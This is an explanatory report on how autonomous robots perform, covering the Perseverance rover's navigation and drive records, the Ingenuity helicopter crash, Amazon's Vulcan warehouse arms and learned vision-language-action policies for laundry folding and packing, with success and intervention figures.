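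### The daily cycle

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally send the Perseverance rover its commands once per sol, a Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes. According to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023), a planning shift begins when an analyst checks data from the last drive to see whether a fault ended it early, whether all six wheels are on the ground and whether there are hazards close to the rover. The analyst then gives a "go" or "no-go" for further driving.

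Rover planners choose the exact path for about the first 30 metres of the next drive, since the rover's latest pictures show that ground well. Beyond that, they set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and let the rover find its own way between them. They also mark keep-out zones around places such as crater rims and sand traps. The time available for driving never exceeded four and a quarter hours in one sol, because the motors are too cold to start early, a low sun spoils the camera images, and the rover usually has to stand still to communicate.

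The team works five days a week, so Friday's plan has to cover three sols. On the second and third, the rover sets off from a spot nobody on Earth has seen yet.

### How the rover chooses a path

Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, repeats a cycle about once per metre. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground ahead. The nearer a stone is, the more its position differs between the two images, so the rover can calculate the distance to most points in view. It adds the results to a height map of the surrounding ground. The software looks as far as 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.

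ENav then lists candidate paths, most promising first, and checks them for safety. A wheel that passes close to a rock could end up beside it or on top of it, so the check uses the lowest and highest positions that each wheel could take. From these it estimates the worst-case values for the rover's tilt, the clearance under its body and the angles of its suspension. A path fails if any of these values is outside its permitted range. The check has to be conservative because nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover, as *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) points out.

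Earlier rovers used a cruder test that treated the vehicle as a disk wide enough to cover it whichever way it faced. The test could therefore reject a gap that the rover would fit through if it faced the right way. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, found that a rover using this test had almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path where rocks covered 15% of the ground.

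The newer check takes more computing. In an example from *MLNav* (2022), a processor like the rover's takes 12 milliseconds per check and needs 377 checks to plan one step, which adds up to about 4.5 seconds. If none of the best-ranked paths passes, the software checks the rest of the list, according to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021). If no path on the list passes, the rover stops and waits for instructions from Earth.

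Perseverance saves time by planning while it drives. A second processor handles the newest images while the main computer chooses the next step, so each choice relies on images taken two steps earlier. Because the rover may have slipped since then, the software rechecks the chosen path just before executing it. The rover measures slip through visual odometry, which tracks visible features from one pair of images to the next to calculate how far the rover has moved. Wheel rotation alone would overstate that distance when the wheels spin in sand.

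ENav evaluates only the shape of the ground. Firm soil and deep sand can have the same shape, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that shape alone does not capture wheel slip or how far the soil gives way. The planners therefore have to spot likely sand traps themselves and mark them as keep-out zones.

### How far and how fast

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, over 90% of it autonomously. The paper's breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for 75.3% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23.4%. The 90% figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground but people had picked the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar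 figure of 88% for the first Martian year and describes it as distance that the system "evaluated". The 75% figure seems a better measure of how much the rover decides for itself. That is still far more than Curiosity, the previous NASA rover, which drove about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

Curiosity's operators rarely used its autonomy because it made the rover so slow.

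| Average speed, metres per hour | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path from Earth | 103 | 82 |
| Avoiding hazards by itself, with visual odometry | 11 | 93 |

Perseverance drives slightly faster when it chooses its own path than when people choose it, though this may be because people take over on difficult ground. Its wheels have the same top speed as Curiosity's, but it travels faster because it processes images more quickly and plans its path while moving.

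In spring 2022 the mission largely set science aside for a month to reach an ancient river delta. Perseverance covered 5 kilometres in 31 sols, and ENav planned 94.8% of the driving. Opportunity, the fastest of the earlier rovers over that distance, had needed 96 sols, and Curiosity had needed 240.

The same campaign included a drive of 699.9 metres over three sols without human review, the longest reported in NASA's papers. On the second sol, the planners added waypoints to the route without knowing where the rover had stopped on the first. They could do this because the rover tracks which leg of the route it has reached and resumes from there. The longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, and the rover drove 403 metres of it in its fully autonomous mode.

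Planners had made this easier by their choice of route. The delta was 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, but they sent the rover 4.8 kilometres around a field of rocks and sand ripples. They expected it to cover 200 to 250 metres per sol on the long route and often less than 50 on the short one, so the detour roughly halved the number of driving days. When the rover later had to work on more difficult ground, it did a smaller share of its driving autonomously. For two months in spring 2024 it did no autonomous driving because the slopes exceeded ENav's 16-degree tilt limit or the rocks were too dense. Engineers had based that limit on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand on Earth. They have since raised it, and Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes steeper than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

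### What ended drives early

Of the 24 drives in the 2022 campaign, 22 continued until their allotted time ran out. One of the other two ended because a software bug reset the computer, and the rover lost four more days of driving as a result.

The other ended because the rover's estimate of its position had become too uncertain. The estimate drifts as the rover drives, and ENav allows for this by keeping further away from the keep-out zones. After 470 metres without a correction from Earth, the margins around two crater rims had grown enough to close the corridor between them. This left no path, so the rover stopped, as the planners had expected. They corrected the position from new images, and the next day the rover drove 245 metres.

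Two early stops in about 64 hours of driving is a low rate, but two events are too few to estimate the rate well, and the team had chosen easy terrain.

The climb out of Jezero Crater in autumn 2024 caused far more trouble. Human planners depend on pictures, and they had judged one slope simple because it looked like ground that both rovers had crossed before. The slope was so loose that many drives ended when wheel slip exceeded the limit, even after the team had raised that limit. The rover got up by driving sideways across the slope, backwards, and both at once, towards a strip where rocks showed through. On another slope, slip exceeded 94%, so a metre of wheel travel moved the rover less than 6 centimetres, and the scientists gave up on their target.

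Steering faults followed. Engineers traced them to settings that they themselves had changed to prevent abrupt braking.

Near the top, the rover came to 75 metres of ground so uniform that visual odometry, which normally succeeds 99.83% of the time, had too few features to track. It failed 34 times on this stretch, accounting for 42% of its failures in the mission up to December 2025, and these failures ended two drives. For the third drive, the planners switched off the rule that stops the rover after repeated failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They accepted this because the ground was firm and the rover can free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. After 26 metres, the rover reached ground with more texture and visual odometry worked again.

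### New abilities in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, only people could correct the drift in Perseverance's estimate of its position, by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. On 2 February 2026, the rover did this itself. After a 159-metre drive, it took five pairs of images, converted them into a view from above and matched them to a stored map. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

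The matching runs on an ordinary commercial chip that NASA installed to communicate with the helicopter Ingenuity. The chip is over 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 memory cells that could not hold their contents. Their software avoids the bad cells and runs the calculation at least twice. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. In February, the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical results.

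An AI model has also done some of the planners' work. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove routes using waypoints from Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in what NASA calls the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude used orbital images and elevation data to set waypoints that avoided sand traps, boulder fields and rocky outcrops. JPL's engineers tested the plan on a detailed simulation of the rover before sending it, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (2026). Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* adds that the engineers made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 variables, and that the drives covered 210 and 246 metres.

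The ScienceAlert headline *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* could describe many of the rover's weekends. The December drives were new because Claude drew the routes instead of human planners, though people still approved them. The two drives are weak evidence of how good Claude's routes are, because ENav would have steered the rover around most rocks on a poor route. Better evidence would come from comparing many of Claude's routes with human planners' routes over the same ground and counting the corrections each needed.

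### Why stopping is usually enough

Mars is a hard place for a machine to survive, but driving there is easy in some ways. The rocks don't move, so a height map stays correct while the rover crosses the area. The rover travels at most about 4 centimetres per second, so it can stop almost on the spot. It also has no traffic behind it when it stops, unlike a taxi on a freeway. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL suspended the mission's operations for twelve days, after which the team resumed normal work.

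Designers can set every limit cautiously, because the mission usually loses only part of a day when the software rejects a safe path. The rover only has to detect that something is outside its limits, and people can then spend hours diagnosing the problem.

Perseverance's autonomy saves time on Mars but does not reduce the labour needed on Earth. Up to 60 engineers have controlled, analysed and maintained this one rover's driving, arm and sampling systems, whereas Waymo has dozens of cars per remote agent.

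The Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, also flew without live control, but it could not stop safely mid-flight as a rover can mid-drive. It navigated by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera, much as the rover's visual odometry does. Engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, which was enough for the first five flights, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*. By its 72nd flight, in January 2024, the helicopter was over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. It rose to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight, according to IFLScience's *First-Ever Aircraft Accident Investigation On Another Planet Carried Out By NASA*. Thirteen seconds later it was on the ground with broken rotor blades.

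SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first chief pilot, attributed the root cause to "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with the slopes. He called this the most likely of several possible explanations, because there was no flight recorder. If he is right, the rover and the helicopter had nearly the same failure within a year. The rover stood still until its planners found a way on, but the helicopter could only stop by landing, and it needed the measurements it had lost to land safely. Any robot that needs working control to come to rest has the same problem, including a walking robot that falls over when its motors cut out.

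Commercial underwater and mining vehicles fit this account, although the evidence is thinner. Rivière and Denain describe Hydrus, an underwater survey vehicle that costs about $45,000, works at depths of up to 300 metres and runs for two hours on a battery. Its maker claims it cuts the cost of certain jobs by up to 75%. Underwater vehicles move slowly through mostly empty water, and many can float to the surface after a fault and wait for a boat. Mine haul trucks are heavier and faster, but the mine's owner controls who else uses the road, so a truck can usually stop where it is. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar, Komatsu and similar companies have deployed thousands of these trucks, which work continuously with "minimal human oversight". They give no intervention rate for the trucks or for Hydrus, so "minimal" could mean one controller for five trucks or for fifty.

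## Warehouse arms that pick and stow goods

Unlike rovers and driverless taxis, which touch only the ground, a warehouse arm has to handle objects, and each touch can shift or bend both the object and those beside it. Amazon's mobile robots have carried whole shelves around its warehouses for more than a decade, but the company is still working on arms that can take single products off those shelves. The most advanced of these is Vulcan, which has one version for putting goods on shelves (stowing) and another for taking them off (picking). Amazon's engineers have published unusually detailed results for both.

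### Why handling objects is harder than moving among them

To slide a book into a full shelf, a robot must push hard enough to move the neighbouring items but gently enough not to crush them. The right force depends on weight, stiffness and friction, none of which a camera measures directly. Force sensors help, but *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the stowing version of Vulcan, reports that soft objects transmit force unreliably. The sensors may register almost nothing while a bagged toy folds up against the edge of the shelf.

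Position errors of a few centimetres, which make no difference to a rover crossing a plain, also matter to an arm stowing goods. When Vulcan judged by sight alone how much space it could make in a compartment, its estimates were on average 36 millimetres too low, more than the thickness of most paperbacks, with a standard deviation of 40 millimetres.

Contact is also hard to simulate, because a slight error in friction or shape can decide whether a simulated object slides, tips over or jams. Amazon's engineers used synthetic pictures to help train Vulcan's vision, but they used data from real robots to learn which stowing attempts would succeed, because items deform and move in unexpected ways.

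Force sensing may be less essential than it seems. By training on more demonstrations, the company Physical Intelligence got robots to turn a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. The designer of the robot challenges that included these tasks told Scientific American that he had expected both to require force sensing. But the company's average success rate across the challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, was only about 52%, which is far too low for a warehouse.

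### How Vulcan stows an item

Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric pods, which are four-sided bookcases divided into small compartments. Elastic bands across each compartment stop the goods from falling out when a mobile robot carries the pod. The bands also obstruct the cameras and the arm.

A person checks each incoming item for damage and removes anything unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids. Conveyors take the rest to a wall with 32 slots beside the arm. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and neural networks trained to see through the bands outline the items in each compartment. The software then estimates the free space by measuring the widest gap and by subtracting the items' combined width from the compartment's width, which gives the gap the arm could open by pushing everything together. If the robot was the last to fill that compartment, the software instead uses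 the arm's measurement from that time, which accounts for how far the contents compress.

Next, the software chooses an item, a compartment and a type of movement together. Suppose the robot has stowed N items in T seconds, and an attempt has probability p of success, taking s seconds if it succeeds and f seconds if it fails. The expected stowing rate after the attempt is

p × (N + 1)/(T + s) + (1 − p) × N/(T + f)

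The software gives priority to attempts that raise this rate the most. In a test at one workcell, this method stowed 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for a simpler rule that ranked movements by their past success.

A separate robot hooks the elastic bands out of the way. The main arm holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. If it needs more room, it slides a thin aluminium plank into the compartment and sweeps the contents to one side. A sensor at the base of the plank measures the forces on it, and the controller adjusts the movement to keep the push at a set force. The distance the plank travels shows how much space has opened up. If the space is too narrow, the item goes back to the wall for another try. Otherwise, the belts feed it into the gap while the paddles close behind it. If the paddles stay as far apart as the item is wide, the item has not gone in,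 and the belts pull it back.

People instead often use the item in their hand to push the others aside, which is quick but bends pages and dents boxes. The plank protects the incoming item from most of that contact.

### What 100,000 attempts showed

By the time of the paper, Vulcan had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts.

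| Type of movement | Attempts | Stowed correctly | Item kept for another try | Dropped, damaged or otherwise faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing into existing space | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Sweeping items aside first | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All | about 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The robot failed about three and a half times as often when it had to push other items, though it was also stowing into fuller compartments in those cases. It dropped items on 3.77% of all attempts and damaged them on 0.24%. The leading cause of drops was the elastic bands, which the robot failed to clear completely on 4.8% of stows. A caught band can fling an item back out. Many damaged items had hit the floor. Others were books whose pages folded against a neighbouring item, or light boxes that were crushed because the paddles gripped everything with the same force.

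The overall success rate combines failures with very different consequences. When an attempt fails but the arm keeps hold of the item, it loses about 20 seconds and no one has to intervene. A person has to deal with a dropped or damaged item. A dropped item can also block the mobile robots, and BTW Media's analysis of Amazon's robots says staff may have to close a much larger area of the floor before they can safely enter.

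In March 2025 Vulcan stowed 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than the 243 averaged by people on the same floor. At that speed and the failure rates above, each robot would drop or damage about ten items an hour. One person loads three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, or 2.8 times what that person could stow by hand. If each dropped or damaged item took a minute to deal with, three robots would take up about half of another person's time, and output per person would fall to about 1.8 times the manual rate. Jams, restarts and repairs would reduce it further.

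### How Vulcan picks an item

The stowing robot can match any of 32 items with any of up to 52 compartments, so it can often find an easy combination. The picking robot, however, has to fetch the particular product a customer ordered.

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes how a robot arm finds the right item in a compartment. A camera on the arm photographs the open compartment, then software outlines each item and compares it with stored pictures of the products that the warehouse's records list for that compartment.

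The arm grips with a suction cup, which holds well only if its whole rim touches the surface. The software therefore builds a 3D model of the item's visible surface and looks for flat patches. The centre of each patch is a possible suction point, which the arm can approach straight on or at a tilt of up to 15 degrees. These points and angles give about 1,000 possible grips per item on average. The software discards those in which the tool would hit something or the cup would touch a neighbouring item. It ranks the rest by how evenly the cup would sit and how close it would be to the item's centre, because an item gripped off-centre can twist and break the seal.

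When an arm pulls an item sideways off a shelf, friction can drag a neighbour out with it, whereas gravity holds the other items down when the arm lifts one from a box. The camera therefore tracks everything in the compartment ten times a second. If the wrong item starts to come out, the arm puts it back. If the suction fails, the software calculates a new grip from the item's new position. These corrections raised the share of successful attempts from 86% to 91%.

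That rate leaves out the requests the robot never attempted.

| January to March 2025 | Requests | Share of requests sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to extract the item | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot extracted it correctly | 4,690 | 71.5% |

When the arm did not attempt a pick, it was usually because the software could not identify the item confidently, classified it as blocked by other goods, or found no suction point the arm could reach without a collision. When an attempt failed, the arm had usually missed the item (65% of failures) or pulled out more than one (26%). Seven attempts caused damage.

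The station ran for about six hours each weekday and received only about 17 requests an hour. The trial is good evidence of how the robot fails, but it shows little about how the robot would perform under a full workload.

### How Amazon fitted the job to the robot

Much of Vulcan's reliability comes from working conditions that Amazon arranged and that a robot tidying a stranger's kitchen would not have. The robot stays in one place under controlled lighting, and the pods come to it. It works in what Rivière and Denain call a "humanless zone", so its arms don't have to avoid people. The warehouse's software also lists what should be in each compartment, with approximate sizes and weights.

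Amazon also chooses which items the robot gets. For picking, the warehouse's existing camera towers photograph the pods, and software checks each item before assigning it to the robot. The software rejects items that it cannot identify, that are blocked by other goods, that lack room to clear the compartment's raised lip, or that have no good surface for suction. The robot failed to find a workable plan for more than 60% of its requests before engineers added this filter, and for less than 20% afterwards.

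People handle the items that the robot does not. If the filter rejects an item, its request goes straight to a manual station. If the robot rejects the item later, a mobile robot carries the whole pod to another station, which can add to congestion on the floor. Amazon says that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the products the company sells. It mainly wants Vulcan to work on the highest and lowest shelves, where people need a ladder or have to crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimate that human stowers would work 4.5% faster if robots handled only the top rows.

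### What declining the hardest items does to the success rate

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 items. It succeeds with 97% of the 800 easier ones and 60% of the 200 hardest.

| | Accepts everything | Declines the hardest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Items attempted | 1,000 | 800 |
| Successes | 896 | 776 |
| Failures | 104 | 24 |
| Measured success rate | 89.6% | 97% |
| Items left for people | 104 | 224 |

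The success rate rises by more than seven points without any change to the robot's policy, but the robot does less of the work and people have to handle more than twice as many items.

Declining items can still save labour, because a failure usually takes more of a person's time than a refusal. In this example, each hard item has a 40% chance of failing, so declining it saves time if handling it by hand takes less than 40% as long as dealing with a failure. If a manual pick takes 15 seconds and a failure takes two minutes, accepting everything requires 208 minutes of human work, while declining the hardest items requires 98. The robot would still have to identify the hard items in advance, which Vulcan's filter does only partly.

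A success rate therefore means little without the share of work the robot accepted. Park and colleagues designed the picking system for up to 80% of customer requests. If the filter passed 80% of requests and the robot completed 71.5% of those, the robot would fill about 57% of all requests, even though it succeeds on 91% of its attempts.

### Stretch and the claim of 99% reliability

Boston Dynamics' Stretch has an easier job because it handles only cardboard boxes, which have large flat faces and do not fold up or slip between elastic bands. Rivière and Denain report that it unloads heavy boxes from containers onto conveyor belts, apparently faster than people, and estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000.

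An employee has to bring Stretch to each container but can plan for it, whereas Vulcan may drop an item at any moment. If emptying a container took two hours and moving the robot took ten minutes, one person could in principle serve twelve robots.

Amazon's published figures for Vulcan are well below the "over 99%, possibly 99.9%" that roboticists gave Rivière and Denain for warehouse robots like Vulcan and Stretch. Even if the robot retried every item it had kept hold of, with the same chances each time, only about 94.7% would end up stowed correctly. More than 99.7% of stowing attempts caused no damage, so the roboticists may have been using a looser definition of success. They may also have been thinking of boxes, or of robots that had improved since early 2025.

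Sealed parcels are easier to grip than loose products, but success rates for picking them have not always reached 99%. Amazon's Robin arm, which picks parcels from a pile with suction cups, had a success rate of about 94% in the test data of *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). BTW Media cites a rate of 98% over more than 200 million parcels, but notes that Amazon did not publish a full count of retries and interventions alongside that figure.

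### How many are in use

By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that grasp products or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Amazon's robotics chief, Scott Dresser. Most of the others move shelves and parcels. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026.

Vulcan has spread slowly. BTW Media reports that the stowing pilot in Spokane, Washington, had six robots in May 2025, with another 30 planned. Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune at the time that more sites in the United States and Germany would follow in 2026. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) puts the wider rollout in 2027 and lists only Spokane and Hamburg as places where Vulcan works.

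Amazon has also withdrawn one system, Blue Jay, which coordinated several arms. The company announced it on its website in October 2025, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), but a note on the same page dated 25 February 2026 says that Amazon no longer uses it. Amazon told reporters that Blue Jay had been a prototype and that its technology would go into other robots, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. Neither source gives a reason for the withdrawal, which could have been unreliable arms, high costs or a change of plan for the buildings.

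## Folding laundry and packing orders with learned policies

Amazon's engineers divided Vulcan's work into steps, such as outlining the items, measuring the gaps and choosing a grip, and built separate software for most of them. This is much harder for a shirt from a laundry basket, because the shirt can lie in many shapes and changes shape each time the robot touches it. Several companies have instead trained a single policy that turns camera images directly into arm movements. Their robots now fold laundry and pack orders for paying customers. The companies themselves report success or autonomy rates between 92% and 99.5%, but these percentages measure different things.

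### From camera images to arm movements

The policies that Physical Intelligence supplies to robot makers are vision-language-action models, which have much the same inner structure as a chatbot. These models take in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints as well as a written instruction, and return a series of movements rather than text (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*).

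Google introduced the name "vision-language-action model" in July 2023 with RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Its engineers took a model that already handled images and text and trained it to output robot actions. In one test, they put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photos of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot moved it towards her photo, although the robot data contained nothing about her. The model had learned what she looks like from the internet and how to move a can from the robot data.

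*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent model that controls a pair of robot arms with three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. The model has two parts. The larger is Gemma 3, a Google model for images and text with four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smaller, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and produces the movements.

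Suppose someone tells the robot to make an espresso. The larger part of the model writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert then produces a chunk, a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, with 50 commands for each second of movement. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the cycle, though it updates the written subtask less often.

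The action expert produces a chunk by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them in several steps towards a movement like those in the training data. Physical Intelligence chose this technique for an earlier model, described in *π0* (2024), partly because there is often more than one good movement. If half the people in the recordings start with the left sleeve and half with the right, a model that predicts the average will reach for the middle of the shirt. A model that starts from random numbers can reach for either sleeve.

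*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports that π0 was pretrained on data from seven types of robot and more than 68 tasks. Some of the robots had one arm, some had two, and some could drive around. Two generations later, the pretraining data had grown to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. After pretraining, fine-tuning on one job takes far fewer recordings, because the model has already learned a lot about how grippers and objects behave.

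### Why copying people is not enough

A policy trained only by imitation learns what people did in the situations they encountered. A skilled demonstrator rarely lets a shirt slide halfway off the table, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from this. The robot will eventually place its gripper slightly wrong and leave the shirt in a position the recordings do not cover, which makes another, larger mistake more likely.

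Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, using a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in a situation taken from the demonstrations. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost J then satisfies

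J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

One factor of T appears because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and the other because it may then get every remaining step wrong. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the number of steps lost. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the policy can get up to 0.0001 × 1,000², or 100, extra steps wrong on average. A rougher calculation gives about 50, since about one run in ten contains a mistake and, if that mistake ruins the rest of the run, an average of 500 steps are lost.

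The result is far better if the policy also trains on situations that it has got itself into. The bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the same example is at most 0.1 instead of 100.

That thousandfold improvement requires both a low error rate and quick recovery from mistakes. In the second bound, ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. These are more varied than the situations in the demonstrations, so an error rate of 0.0001 is harder to achieve. And u is small only if the expert can recover quickly. If untangling a shirt takes the expert 50 steps, u may be 50 and the bound rises to 5. If nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. Corrections are therefore most useful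 in jobs where mistakes are reversible, such as folding towels, where the robot can shake out a badly folded towel and start again.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, runs the current policy, has an expert give the right action for each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains. They tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. A person cannot easily look at a photograph of a robot arm and name the right angle for each of twelve joints, so robotics engineers usually let someone take over the controls when the robot goes wrong and record that person's actions.

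Both bounds describe the worst case, and real policies often recover from small errors without special training. Still, Physical Intelligence reports in *π*0.6* (2025), its own account of its model, that it is easy to get a robot to succeed half of the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

A person correcting a robot has to notice the right moment to step in, and taking over mid-movement is disruptive. Corrections also do little to make the robot faster. Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, therefore combines corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying the job and learning which actions led to good results.

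Recap starts with a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations of the job. The robot attempts the job several hundred times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who takes over when it goes wrong. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

A single score for a whole attempt does not show which movement caused a failure. For example, a robot may be unable to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine because it gripped the basket at the wrong angle much earlier. To find such mistakes, the engineers train a second neural network, called a value function, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain before the job is done. During training, they count a failed attempt as very far from done.

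The software compares the value function's estimate of how many steps remain at each moment with its estimate 50 steps later. Suppose the first estimate is 300. If the later estimate is 230, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its movements have an advantage of +20. If the later estimate is 290, the robot has made only 10 steps' worth of progress, and the advantage is −40. A bad grip on the portafilter should produce a negative advantage at the moment of gripping, before the robot reaches the machine.

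The software then labels each movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, except that human corrections always count as positive. The engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they reduced this to about 10% so that the robot would favour its fastest work.

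Finally, the engineers retrain the policy on all the data, including the failures, with the label as an extra input. The policy learns both good and bad movements and uses the label to tell them apart. When the robot is working, its input always includes the positive label. On the same T-shirt data, this method gave much higher throughput than two standard reinforcement learning methods, one of which gives poor movements much less weight.

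Amin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks and compared the final policy with the one they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Change in throughput | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | About 50% higher | Above 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than doubled | Below 90% |
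| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

The failure rate roughly halved for folding the button-up shirt and making espresso, with modest amounts of data. The espresso policy learned from 414 attempts that the robot made alone and 429 with corrections, or about 47 hours of robot time if each attempt took the full 200 seconds. Box assembly got slower after the first round of training, then improved in the second.

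Another test shows that the method can remove a specific fault. The engineers laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar face down, and counted any such fold as a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The longest run that Amin and colleagues report is 13 hours of making espresso. On its web page, the company describes the robot making drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., an 18-hour span, and does not explain the difference. The robot also spent more than two hours folding 50 items of laundry in a home that was new to it, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

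The success rates suggest that the robot still failed some attempts while running "without interruption". A robot that uses all 200 seconds for each espresso makes 18 attempts an hour, or 234 in 13 hours. At a success rate of 90%, about 23 of those would fail. Many failures in such tests are harmless, however. Most of those in box assembly were timeouts, and a box finished a minute after the ten-minute limit is still usable.

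The training itself needs a lot of supervision. People score the attempts, correct the robot and put the objects back between attempts, and they must repeat this for each new job. Physical Intelligence may be reducing this work. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) claims that, on many tasks, a newer general model performs as well as models trained for a single job.

### A laundromat and a warehouse

In an assessment published on 10 February 2026, Rivière and Denain described laundry folding as still at the lab stage. Two weeks later, in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) described two companies that were using its π0.6 model for paying customers. Each company wrote the account of its own robots.

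Weave Robotics uses a robot to fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. Customers bring T-shirts, long sleeves, shorts and trousers in many sizes and fabrics, and one corner misplaced early on can spoil the finished fold. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* gives the robot's autonomy as 92% and attributes the figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Weave's text does not state this number. Its chart plots autonomy "as percentage of total time", so the 92% appears to be an autonomy share in the sense used above, not the percentage of garments the robot folded by itself.

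Over eight hours, the remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes of human control or correction. Weave's remote specialists step in until the folds are presentable, so some interventions probably improve a fold the robot would have finished badly, while others help a robot that cannot continue.

Weave's other published figures show the effect of its own data. Two versions of the model were fine-tuned on laundry, and the one whose pretraining also included Weave's recordings had 42% fewer missed grasps and 50% fewer interventions per full load. Weave counted a missed grasp only when the robot missed at least twice in a row. The improvement is large, but Weave does not give the number of loads or any margin of error. The chart's scale runs up to 20 interventions per load, which suggests that the robot still needed several per load even with the added data.

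Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. The company published a continuous film of one robot working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, but it does not define the percentage. If the figure is a share of time, as Weave's is, people controlled or corrected the robot for 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. If it is a share of items, about 48 items would have needed help in eight hours, based on the rate of 165 items an hour (1,320 in total) that RoboHorizon reports.

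If Ultra's figure measures time, one person helping full-time could serve at most 27 robots at Ultra's rate and 12 at Weave's. This ignores queues and assumes that nobody has to watch the robots between interventions. Ultra says its intervention system steps in "when the model stumbles", but doesn't say whether a person or an automatic failure detector notices the stumble.

Ultra may have picked one of its better shifts to publish, but the shift took place in a customer's warehouse with real orders, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory test of the same length.

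### A day of napkins

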